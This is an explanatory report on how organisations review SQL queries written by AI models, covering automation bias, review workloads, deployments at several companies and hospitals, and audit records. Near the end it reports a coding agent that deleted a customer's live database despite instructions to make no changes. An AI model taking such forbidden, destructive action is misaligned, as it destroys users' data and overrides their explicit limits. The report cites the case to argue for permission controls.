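A reviewer usually sees the assistant's answer before forming her own, which can lead to automation bias. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick showed the effect in 1999 with students in a simple flight simulator. Some had an automated aid that alerted them to events, and others had only the instruments, which showed every event correctly. When the aid failed to give an alert, the students who had it missed 41 percent of the events, compared with 3 percent for those without it.

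Experience reduces the bias but does not remove it. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group classified 82 percent correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, the figures were 80 and 20 percent.

Steady performance also makes people less watchful. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) had volunteers monitor an automated engine system while they steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel. The volunteers caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and 82 percent when it alternated between high and low. Volunteers whose only task was monitoring caught most failures either way. A bank analyst who approves queries between other tasks, from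 an assistant that has been right for weeks, is in much the same position as the volunteers who caught the fewest failures.

### When errors are rare

Suppose a reviewer checks 40 queries a day from an assistant that is 99.9 percent accurate. Over 25 working days, she will see one wrong query on average, and there is a 37 percent chance she will see none. In Rai's study, by contrast, more than two in five answers were wrong.

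Rarity alone makes people more likely to miss what they are looking for. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything learn that "nothing there" is nearly always right, and they give that answer sooner.

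Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs (2014) studied even rarer targets, using data from a mobile phone game in which players search luggage for banned items. Players found 92 percent of the items that appeared in more than 1 percent of bags, but only 27 percent of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15 percent. Wrong queries from a 99.9 percent accurate assistant would be about as rare as the items in the second group, but the comparison is loose. The players regularly found other banned items, so the study shows how people miss a rare kind of target but doesn't show how they cope with weeks of finding nothing.

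Reading a query also differs from scanning a picture, because a reviewer who works through each filter and join can't stop early without skipping a step. No one has repeated these experiments with SQL. When errors are rare, false alarms should fall too, because people who expect few errors are slower to report one. If Rai's students had judged answers from an assistant that was 99.9 percent accurate, they would probably have caught fewer than 48 percent of the wrong answers and rejected fewer than 30 percent of the correct ones.

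The organisation also can't tell how well its reviewer is doing. In a year of 250 working days she checks 10,000 queries, about 10 of them wrong, and normally nobody knows about the wrong ones she misses. Even if the organisation learned that she had caught 7 of the 10, her true catch rate could be anywhere from 35 to 93 percent.

### Lessons from spreadsheets and medicines

Spreadsheet inspection is probably the closest comparison to query review, because formulas can also be wrong without triggering an error message. In 1999 Raymond Panko, a researcher on spreadsheet errors, reported an experiment in which students looked for errors planted in a spreadsheet. Students working alone found 63 percent of the errors, while groups of three found 83 percent.

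If the three members of a group had missed errors independently of each other, the group should have found

1 − 0.37³ ≈ 95 percent

The shortfall suggests that some errors are hard for everyone to catch, so a second or third reviewer adds less than they would if reviewers missed errors independently. Panko's result applies fairly well to reading SQL, but his students knew that the spreadsheet contained errors, so his 63 percent detection rate is more likely to be too high than too low for someone reviewing a very accurate assistant.

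Hospitals have long required two nurses to check certain medicines. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed nurses giving 5,140 doses to children in an Australian hospital. When the rules required a double check, the second nurse worked independently in only about 1 percent of cases. In more than 90 percent, she already knew the first nurse's answer, for example because she had been told the dose to confirm. The researchers found no clear reduction in errors from the required checks.

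In a simulation published in 2018, Amy Douglass and colleagues randomly assigned emergency and intensive-care nurses to check medicines alone or in pairs, and the pairs caught errors more often. The pairs always noticed a wrong vial, while single nurses noticed it 54 percent of the time. When the dose was wrong for the patient's weight, only 33 percent of pairs and 9 percent of single nurses noticed.

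Anyone who looks can spot the wrong vial or a query on an obviously wrong table, but a reviewer has to redo the calculation to catch the wrong dose or the double-counted loan. Checking a medicine is otherwise simpler than checking a query, because the nurses can compare the drug with a written prescription. The practice Westbrook observed is still a warning for organisations that require approval of every query, because a reviewer who starts from the assistant's SQL and result is in the same position as the second nurse.

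### Does review add anything at 99.9 percent?

A sceptic could argue that when an assistant is very accurate, human review makes the final queries worse. Analysts make more errors than the assistant, and reviewers miss most of the rare errors and sometimes replace a correct query with a wrong one.

A calculation with assumed rates can support this claim. Suppose reviewers catch 70 percent of wrong queries, reject 2 percent of correct ones and replace each query they reject. Suppose also that 7 percent of the replacements are wrong, roughly the error rate of the people who took the BIRD test.

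| What happens after a rejection | Wrong answers per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|
| No review at all | 1.00 |
| The reviewer's new query replaces the old one | 1.75 |
| A third person compares the two whenever their results differ | 0.55 |

In the second row, reviewers remove about 0.65 errors per thousand queries but add 1.4, because they rewrite about 20 correct queries. With these numbers, review reduces errors only if reviewers reject fewer than about 0.9 percent of correct queries. The third row assumes that the third person picks the right query nine times out of ten.

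Good evidence supports the claim that people make more errors than a 99.9 percent accurate assistant would. The people who took the BIRD test fell well short of that level, and Ipeirotis and Zheng's participants got only 64 percent right by hand. But these people worked on unfamiliar databases under test conditions. An analyst who has prepared the same loan report for five years should do much better on it. A checker who is less accurate than the assistant can also still be useful, as long as the two make different mistakes. For example, a checker who knows that one loan can have several pieces of collateral can catch the Harbour Mills error even if her own SQL is often clumsy.

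A sceptic can cite catch rates of 27 percent in Mitroff and Biggs's game and one-third in Parasuraman's simulator as evidence that reviewers miss most rare errors. A low catch rate weakens the case for routine review, but not the case for reviewing the most consequential figures. Even if reviewers catch only 27 percent of errors, a 15-dollar review pays for itself once an error would cost more than about 56,000 dollars. Automatic checks can also make errors less rare among the queries that reach a reviewer. In the earlier example, one in 79 flagged queries was wrong, so a reviewer who checked 40 a day would meet an error about every two days.

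Rai's 30 percent figure for rejecting correct queries comes from students who couldn't read SQL, and there is no comparable figure for experts. Rejecting a correct query does lasting damage only if a wrong one replaces it. An organisation can prevent most of that damage by treating a rejection as a disagreement to settle, as in the third row of the table. The sceptic is therefore right about organisations that have every query checked and always use the reviewer's version, but has a much weaker case against selective review.

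### Planted errors and independent queries

One way to counter the rarity of wrong queries is to plant errors among the real ones. Airports do something similar with software that inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of luggage. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that volunteers missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback after each answer.

If an organisation added two wrong queries to the reviewer's 40 each day, she would see 50 planted errors for every real one. Reviewing them would take about 5 percent more time. After 25 days, the organisation would have a usable estimate of her catch rate. If she caught 35 of the 50, the rate would probably lie between 55 and 82 percent. The best errors to plant are silent ones that the assistant has made before, because reviewers may learn to recognise artificial ones. The organisation would also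 need to make sure nobody uses the results of planted queries. No published study has tested this method in SQL review, so the evidence for it is indirect.

A stronger check, which takes more work, is for an analyst to write her own query before she sees the assistant's and then compare the results. This largely avoids automation bias because she has no answer to defer to. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* cites experiments in which people who had to engage with a task before seeing the AI's answer overrelied on it less often, though this took more effort. When Zhu and Choi corrected BIRD, each expert likewise investigated a question before reading the AI reviewer's report, and three experts met to settle any substantive disagreement.

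Two people can still make the same mistake. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written independently to the same specification and ran each on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have by chance. Two queries that use the same wrong definition from a semantic layer will also agree, even though both are wrong.

The other drawback is the number of disagreements. If the analyst gets 7 percent of her queries wrong, 1,000 comparisons will produce about 70 disagreements caused by her errors and at most one caused by the assistant's. Writing the query also takes time. People who worked by hand in Ipeirotis and Zheng's study took about 10 minutes per question. An independent query therefore makes sense for a figure in the annual accounts, but not for everyday questions.

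### Explanations, known totals and workload

The evidence is mixed on whether explanations in ordinary language let non-experts check a query, although suppliers often suggest they do. Rai and colleagues showed one group of students only the model's confidence score. A second group also saw which words in the question had influenced the model, and a third saw all of this plus a description of each step of the query. The groups caught 49, 49 and 45 percent of wrong answers respectively, so the fullest explanation didn't help and may have made students more trusting. Ning and colleagues tested step-by-step explanations, diagrams and a chatbot. Participants repaired between 53 and 60 percent of queries with these tools and 55 percent without them, differences that could be due to chance.

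*SQLucid* (2024) describes a more successful tool. The tool explains the query step by step, shows the rows that remain after each step, and lets users correct a wrong step in their own words. Its developers tested it on 30 people, half of whom had never used SQL. The first query was correct in 48 percent of tasks. After users checked and edited the queries, 85 percent of the tasks they completed were correct, compared with 67 and 56 percent for two older tools. People new to SQL completed an average of 5.4 of 8 tasks correctly, almost as many as the experts' 5.9.

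The test had no group without a tool, and errors were common in it. Still, the intermediate rows plausibly explain the better result. A description of the faulty Harbour Mills query can sound right, as in the round-trip critique, but the rows after the join would show the duplicate loan.

Comparing a result with a known total takes less effort, and it works for people who can't read SQL. No experiment has tested it on AI-written queries, but Ferman and Finamor's finding suggests why it should help, since a wrong figure that looks plausible alone can be surprising next to a known total. If the screen shows that Harbour Mills owes 13 million dollars in total, the credit officer doesn't have to remember it. The method requires a total from an independent source, and it misses errors that leave the total unchanged. For example, the earlier query that used each patient's first HbA1c result would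 return a list of the right length with the wrong patient on it.

A reviewer with too many queries will skip some of these checks. At the 12 minutes per review assumed earlier, 40 queries fill an eight-hour day with no breaks. At 80 queries a day, the reviewer has 6 minutes for each, barely more than the 5.5 minutes that Sullivan and colleagues' participants typically needed just to understand a complex query.

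Long sessions are a problem even at a reasonable pace. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth, who studied British radar operators, found that people watching for rare signals began to miss more of them within half an hour. His results and Parasuraman's support short review sessions with no other work at the same time. Neither gives a safe number of queries per day, but an organisation that plants errors can find its own limit by comparing a reviewer's catch rate at 20 queries a day with her rate at 40.

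## How review is organised in practice

A reviewer who can check perhaps 40 queries a day can't review every question from staff at a bank or hospital. In the deployments described below, the person who asks the question usually checks the answer, while experts work on the definitions and example queries that the assistant uses. The organisations reported nearly all of the results themselves, and none of the results include the number of wrong answers that users caught.

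### Analysts at a drug company

The drug company MSD (Merck in the US) worked with Amazon Web Services (AWS) to build an assistant that writes SQL queries for analysts who study insurance claims and patient records. *How MSD uses Amazon Bedrock to translate natural language into SQL*, which Turzhitsky, Nomula and Sun wrote with AWS engineers, explains that the model returns each query with its interpretation of the question. The analyst compares that interpretation with what she meant before she runs the query. The model writes the interpretation before the SQL, so this check can show that the model misunderstood the question, but not that the SQL departs from a correct interpretation.

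Analysts often search for long lists of diagnosis codes, which a model may copy wrongly. The assistant therefore writes a placeholder, CODE_X, which the analyst replaces with the real list. This also forces her to look at the query before it runs.

AWS advertises a significant reduction in query time, but its post gives no measurement, only the claim that the time could fall from hours to minutes. *Real-World Data Large Language Model Assistive SQL Coding System*, a May 2026 conference abstract by Turzhitsky, Nomula and colleagues, reports a small test on synthetic Medicare claims. The first query was right for 33 of 40 questions (82.5 percent), and a second attempt raised the total to 39 (97.5 percent). With so few questions, the true first-attempt accuracy could be anywhere from about 68 to 91 percent.

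The higher figure is also hard to achieve at work because, unlike in a test, there is no answer key to show that the first query was wrong. An analyst who receives a plausible but wrong count has no reason to try again. MSD had begun using the assistant on real claims and patient records, and a study of the time it saves was still being planned.

### Clinical staff in Nottingham

*ClinQueryAgent* (Boyle, Dranfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an NHS assistant in Nottingham and Nottinghamshire for staff who can't read SQL. Its model combines concepts from a library of 16,452 that the local NHS has defined into a short expression, such as "Diabetes type II AND Semaglutide last 3 months" (semaglutide is a diabetes drug). Other software turns the expression into SQL and runs it inside the NHS network, so the model never receives patient data. Users can check the expression before they open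 the list of patients, and can ask for changes.

Between June 2025 and February 2026, 128 staff held 354 chats with the assistant. They used it for tasks much like the HbA1c recall list. One practice manager, for instance, asked it to find patients aged 75 or older who took at least 15 medicines and had not had a medication review.

The researchers tested the assistant on 82 requests from real users, asked one at a time. On average, its lists included 74 percent of the patients they should have, and 71 percent of the patients listed belonged there. The researchers wrote the reference queries themselves, so some of the mismatch may reflect reasonable differences of interpretation. Even so, a clinic could not safely send recall letters from such lists without checking them further.

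Boyle and colleagues argue that clinicians can easily verify the expressions and that most first drafts were acceptable. They point out that users opened the results in 65 percent of chats. But users can open a list without checking it, and they also opened the results in half of the 18 chats they rated unhelpful. Users rated only 47 chats in all, 29 of them positively.

Whether a wrong answer is noticed can depend on who asked the question. In one reported error, a pharmacist asked how many patients were taking PERT (pancreatic enzyme replacement therapy), and the assistant counted patients on pertuzumab, a cancer drug. The pharmacist rated the answer negatively, but a receptionist might have passed the number on.

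### A financial data service and a regulated client

Kensho, an AI company owned by the financial data supplier S&P Global, uses a text-to-SQL assistant called FLINT in one of its data services. Its databases pose problems similar to those at banks and insurers. Sehanobish, Gomes Coelho and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Benchmarks to Production* that the tables store terms such as "annual" and "total revenue" as numeric codes, so a query with the wrong code still runs but returns the wrong figure. The analyst who asked the question can inspect the SQL, the codes and the intermediate steps.

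Kensho's researchers tested FLINT on 359 questions from the service's logs. Under strict marking, it got 69 percent right on company financials and 65 percent on transactions such as mergers. The 117 queries marked wrong all ran, but when the researchers read through them, they found that many had returned the right values with an extra or missing minor column. They put the effective accuracy at about 85 percent for financials and 76 percent for transactions. Other failures occurred because "stock price" has several meanings and FLINT chose the wrong one.

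In daily use, Kensho has no correct answers to check results against, so it watches for empty or unusually large results, unexpected gaps in the data, and users rewording a question they have just asked. These signals would not flag the $20 million Harbour Mills total, because it is a single ordinary-looking number.

In *Text-to-SQL*, a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) blog post, Martines and Dou describe a query-writing assistant built for a "highly regulated entity" whose sector they don't name. The client would not send information about its database to an outside model, so BCG and its partner Scale AI adapted open models and ran them in the client's private cloud. The client's staff tested the assistant before its release, and people continue to review the data that trains it. Martines and Dou report "acceptable performance levels" without a figure and don't say who checks an answer before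 someone uses it.

Buyers should ask whether the reviewers a supplier describes are people. *NL2SQL with Iterative Self-Refinement* (2026) presents a system whose checkers include an "Insurance Domain Specialist" and a "SQL Data Analyst", both of which are roles played by a language model. The system's reported accuracy of about 90 percent comes from 60 test queries, 50 of them from a synthetic dataset.

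### Uber's check before the SQL exists

Uber added a check to its internal assistant after users complained that it chose the wrong tables. The assistant now proposes a list of tables, and the user either clicks "Looks Good" or edits the list before the model writes any SQL (Khune, Busch and Johnson, *QueryGPT*, 2024). The complaints seem to have been justified, as *Text-to-SQL for Enterprise Data Analytics* (2025) cites an overlap of about 50 percent between the tables the assistant chose and the right ones in Uber's own tests.

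This step suits people who know their data but not SQL. It could catch a query on an abandoned customer table, although a hurried user may click the button without reading the list. It would not catch the error in the Harbour Mills loan query, which joined the two correct tables incorrectly.

Uber reported about 300 users a day, 78 percent of whom said the assistant saved them time compared with writing a query from scratch. The company also estimated that a query took 3 minutes instead of 10. These figures do not show how many queries were correct, and it is unclear whether the estimate includes time for checking.

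Another option is to let the model choose when to consult the user. In *HLR-SQL* by Eckmann, Urban and colleagues (2026), the model is instructed to do so after a database error or when it detects an ambiguity. On a benchmark with many joins, accuracy was 22.6 percent higher than that of the best existing systems with the user's help, and 9.5 percent higher without it. A silent error meets neither condition, so a fixed confirmation step is safer for important queries.

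### Approving a definition once

With verified queries and a semantic layer, experts review the definition behind many answers instead of each answer. This can save a lot of time because people ask similar questions. In *SQLGenie*, Ghosh, Jain and Yenigalla (2025) analysed 14,000 queries at Amazon and found that 350 templates covered about 13,100 of them. If an expert spent two hours on each template, approving them all would take 700 hours. Checking the 13,100 queries one by one at 12 minutes each would take 2,620 hours, and the work would start again with the next batch. Even with approved templates, someone would still have to check that the assistant chose the right template and filled in the right dates and filters, and review the other 900 queries separately.

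Even a few good examples help. Kensho's experts spent about 18 hours writing 27 examples for company financials and about 12 hours writing 18 for transactions. Without these examples, FLINT's accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on company financials and 25 on transactions.

If an organisation approved a query with a faulty definition for general use, the assistant could repeat the error in its answer to every similar question. For example, a demonstration query in the AWS post finds female hospital patients with diabetes by checking only the diagnosis on admission. It would miss a woman admitted with a broken hip whose diabetes is recorded as a second diagnosis.

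It therefore matters who can add to the approved set of example queries. *FD-NL2SQL* (Roy Chowdhury, Anvekar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for cancer trial data in which a clinician's corrections join the set only after approval. But the software also makes small changes to existing queries and keeps any altered version that returns at least one row. Returning a row is no evidence that the query is right.

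At Amazon, a query counts as verified once an AI critic finds no remaining faults. On Amazon's test set of real questions, a version of its assistant that reused verified queries as examples scored 81.5 percent, while a slower version that wrote every query from scratch scored 84.6 percent. An organisation that relies on the word "verified" should reserve it for queries that a named expert has approved and give each approval an expiry date.

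Two large data platforms already have features that support human review. Snowflake's assistant, Cortex Analyst, can store a verified query with the question it answers, the approver's name and the date. Databricks' assistant, Genie, can label an answer as trusted if it comes from a query or function that the customer's experts supplied.

### Questions outside the approved set

Both products can write new SQL when no approved query fits. The user then has to notice a missing label, which is easy to overlook. Amazon's assistant switches to a longer procedure in which several models plan, write and criticise a new query. This may improve the answer, but no expert has approved the query.

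The Nottingham assistant is more restrictive because it can use only existing concepts. It can't find patients with a new disease until someone defines a concept for it. This is safer as long as the assistant reports when it can't answer. In one case, an analyst asked about people aged 15 and over. The assistant failed to find the right concept, wrongly treated it as missing and gave an approximate answer.

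A reasonable rule is to mark such answers as unapproved and allow them only for exploration. For a recall list or regulatory return, the software should block them and send the question to an analyst. If the same question keeps coming up, the analyst can add it to the approved set. Kensho estimates that a new example takes about 30 minutes, but a definition that several departments must agree on will take longer.

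### What reviewers need to see

In *Keeping AI-Powered BI Honest*, Shetty (2026), a data practitioner, recalls a pilot that failed despite human review. The reviewers glanced at the SQL, found it plausible and passed the answer on. Two weeks later, the finance department found that a figure managers had already acted on didn't match its records. Shetty also noticed that unsure reviewers approved queries because rejecting them felt rude.

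His remedy is a screen that shows the original question, the business terms and filters in plain language, and the expected form of the result. He also recommends a list of sensitive tables for which every query needs approval, and a button that sends doubtful cases to a specialist. This is one person's experience, but it is consistent with the experiments in which people accepted wrong answers when they could see the SQL. The two invented workflows below apply the same ideas.

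### Illustration: a hospital recall list

The manager of a clinic with 1,000 diabetic patients wants to call in those whose latest HbA1c is above 9%. The clinic places recall lists in its strictest tier of review because a missed patient could lose her sight. Two people must approve the list before anyone sends letters.

The assistant first asks whether to include patients who have had no test, and the manager says yes. It then uses the approved definition of "latest HbA1c" to list 250 patients, 150 with a high result and 100 with no test.

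Software then tests the query on invented patients, including one like P1, whose high result is out of date. It checks that nobody appears twice, and that the 250 patients on the list and the 750 left off add up to the 1,000 on the clinic's diabetes register. It also checks that every laboratory has sent its recent results and that the values are possible. Some laboratories report HbA1c in millimoles per mole, a unit in which a healthy person might have a result of 35. A query that treated those numbers as percentages would list every patient those laboratories had tested.

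The first reviewer is an analyst who reads SQL and knows the laboratory tables. The second is a diabetes nurse, who sees the question, the definition in plain language, the counts, and the dated results of some patients on the list and some left off it. A random sample of the excluded patients is a weak check on its own, because if the query had wrongly left off 5 percent of the 750, a sample of 20 would include none of them more than a third of the time. The software therefore also picks doubtful cases, such as patients with results from two laboratories.

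Either reviewer can reject the list or refer it to the clinical safety officer. Once both have approved it, the clinic sends the first 25 letters, and the nurse opens those patients' charts before the rest go out.

Suppose a patient phones three weeks later to ask why she received no letter. Her laboratory had started storing HbA1c results under a new code, so the query used her previous result. The totals had still added up to 1,000. The analyst corrects the definition, reruns the query on a saved copy of the original data and finds 11 more missing patients. The clinic phones all 12 people and records the error in its hazard log.

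### Illustration: a bank's capital return

The bank in the earlier capital example reports a ratio of 8.02 percent, just above the 8 percent minimum. If its reported 12,500 million dollars of risk-weighted assets left out more than 37.5 million, the true ratio would be below the minimum. The bank therefore puts the figure in its strictest tier and shows this margin to the reviewers.

An analyst drafted the query with the assistant's help a year ago, and the bank has run it unchanged every quarter since experts approved it. To approve it, the experts needed more evidence than agreement among several drafts. *VeriPIE* (2026), a paper on financial queries, proposes that the system also produce a plan of the query's operations, which independent validators can examine and challenge. Such a plan shows what the query calculates, but the experts still have to decide whether the regulator is asking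 for that calculation.

This quarter the bank has bought a portfolio of loans, and 50 million dollars' worth of them have no risk category yet. The query joins each loan to a table of risk categories and keeps only the loans with a match. The approved SQL, though unchanged, therefore omits the uncategorised loans and gives the wrong total.

Comparing the total with last quarter's does not reveal a problem, because the rest of the new portfolio has increased the total as expected. But the software also adds up the loan balances before and after each join, and compares the total with the general ledger. Both checks show that 50 million is missing.

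A specialist in regulatory reporting, who can read SQL and knows the capital rules, examines the missing loans. She writes her own query for the total before she looks at the approved one. A colleague from the risk department, who does not report to her manager, checks which category each loan belongs in. They conclude that the loans count in full, which raises risk-weighted assets to 12,550 million and lowers the ratio to 7.99 percent.

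The query is now right, and the bank has a real capital shortfall to report. Both reviewers sign the record, and the finance director approves the return. Software copies the figure into the form so nobody has to retype it. If the bank had found the error after filing, it would have had to tell its supervisor, file a corrected return and keep the records of both versions.

### The record behind a number

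To reconstruct a figure later, someone needs more than the SQL. For the clinic's list, the record might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Patients whose latest HbA1c is above 9, including those without a test |
| SQL | The full text, with the version of each definition it used |
| Data version | Copy of the clinic's database from 1 October, 6:00 |
| Model version | The exact release, with the instructions given to it |
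| Result | 250 patient numbers |
| Reviewers | The analyst and the diabetes nurse, by name |
| Decision | Approved on 2 October |
| Reason | Totals match the register; nurse checked results for 40 patients |

The data version is often the hardest to keep because databases overwrite old values. Some can return to an earlier state, but only for a limited time, which in Snowflake is at most 90 days. A regulator may ask about a figure years later, so for important results the organisation should save the rows that the query used.

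The saved SQL is what lets someone reproduce the figure, while the model version helps to find other answers from a faulty release.

The reviewer should write down what she compared and what she left unchecked, because a reason for approval such as "looks fine" is little help. The record should also include where the result went, because a database log doesn't show, for example, that someone pasted a total into a board report.

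Answers that nobody reviewed need a record too. Shetty advises logging why the software let each one through, so that the organisation can later tell "approved by a human" from "approved by silence". To limit how much patient data these records repeat, the organisation can store patient numbers instead of names. It can also restrict who may read the records.

### Sampling the answers that nobody reviewed

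In the earlier example, a company reviewed 500 high-stakes queries a month and let the other 9,500 run unreviewed. An analyst could check 100 of those at random each month. At 12 minutes per query, this would take 20 hours and cost 1,500 dollars.

Such a sample can't confirm an accuracy of 99.9 percent. Collecting the 3,000 answers needed would take two and a half years, and the supplier would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

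The sample is much better at revealing a sudden decline. If an update raises the error rate to 3 percent, the 100 answers have a 95 percent chance of including at least one wrong one. If the analyst catches 70 percent of wrong answers, she has about an 88 percent chance of finding at least one.

The company can also check one recent answer for each definition in the semantic layer. A random sample consists mostly of popular questions, so it may never include a definition that staff use only for a yearly report. Because errors cluster, checking one answer per definition may find more faults than a random sample for the same effort.

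A third group can be suspicious answers, such as empty results or answers to questions that a user reworded several times. The company should keep these out of its estimate of the error rate, because it chose them for looking suspicious. It also shouldn't count a lack of complaints as evidence of accuracy. In Nottingham, users gave no rating in 87 percent of chats.

### When to tighten review

Some events should put answers back under review even if the latest sample was clean:

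| Event | What to recheck |
|---|---|
| New model or new instructions | A fixed set of test questions, and recent real questions on both versions |
| Changed table or column | Every approved query and definition that uses it |
| New data source | Totals against the source, and records that fail to match in a join |
| Discovered error | Every answer that shares its likely cause |
| New group of users or new use | A sample of their questions, and the stakes tier |

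When the model changes, the organisation can run the old and new versions side by side on a week of logged questions. An analyst then examines the questions where the versions differ, plus a few where they agree, since both may make the same mistake. A small change in the overall score is weak evidence that the new version is better or worse. Uber found that repeated tests of an unchanged system could differ by about 5 percent, so its engineers look for patterns of errors over a longer period.

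A changed column can be harder to notice than a new model. For example, if a laboratory switches its HbA1c column from percentages to millimoles per mole, every old query still runs. Database maintainers therefore need a list of the approved queries that depend on each column, and they should rerun those queries before a change takes effect.

The organisation should decide in advance when the tighter review will end. It could, for example, require 300 answers in a row without an error, which would support an error rate below 1 percent. One reviewer checking 40 answers a day would need about eight working days. The organisation should also ask its supplier for notice of updates or the right to stay on a fixed version, since otherwise the model may change without anyone starting a review.

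### Tracing past results

Suppose the bank discovers in October that its definition of "secured lending" has included repaid loans since March. Correcting the definition fixes future answers, but some of the old figures are still in use.

The bank first stops the assistant from using the definition, then searches its records for every answer that used it. It also searches the SQL for the faulty condition, because the model may have copied that condition into a query without naming the definition. Verified queries and test answers need the same search.

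The search might find 400 answers. The bank then reruns each query with the corrected definition on the data as it stood at the time. Perhaps 130 answers change. Most of these came from explorations that nobody acted on, but nine went into credit decisions and one into a regulatory return.

Someone has to look at those ten answers first, even if others changed by more. The bank tells the people who received them, corrects the return if necessary and reconsiders the credit decisions. It keeps the old records and links them to the corrected ones, because an auditor may need to know what the bank believed when it made a decision.

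If the records don't show where results went, the bank has to ask every user who received one of the 130 figures, and some of them will have left or won't remember.

### Queries that change data

An assistant that only answers questions does not need write access to the database. Kensho runs FLINT through a read-only connection and also blocks queries that contain commands for changing data. The read-only connection is the stronger safeguard, because a filter that searches for words such as UPDATE can miss a SELECT query that calls a stored program, which in some databases can change records.

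Instructions to the model are not a substitute for permissions. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a trial, although the customer had told it to make no changes. The agent could delete it because it had access to the live data. Replit responded by separating its customers' development databases from their live ones.

If an organisation wants the assistant to help change data, the assistant can draft the SQL, but a different account should run it after a person responsible for that data has approved the exact text. Before approving it, that person runs a SELECT query with the same filter to see which rows the change would affect. If anyone alters the text after approval, the approval should lapse.

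Suppose that Harbour Mills has repaid loan L2 and the bank wants to set its balance to zero. The change can run as a transaction, which lets the database hold it provisionally:

```sql
BEGIN;

UPDATE loans
SET balance = 0
WHERE loan_id = 'L2';

-- Continue only if exactly one row has changed.
COMMIT;
```

The database reports how many rows the UPDATE changed. If the number is 1, as expected, the operator enters COMMIT to make the change permanent. If the filter is missing and the number is 40,000, the operator enters ROLLBACK to restore the old balances. The row count doesn't show that L2 was the right loan, so the approver also has to check the repayment.

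Rolling back a transaction can't recall a letter or payment that another system has already sent, so the organisation should hold such actions until after the final check. Direct SQL is usually the wrong way to correct a loan balance, because a correcting entry in the lending system also updates the general ledger and records who made the change and why.
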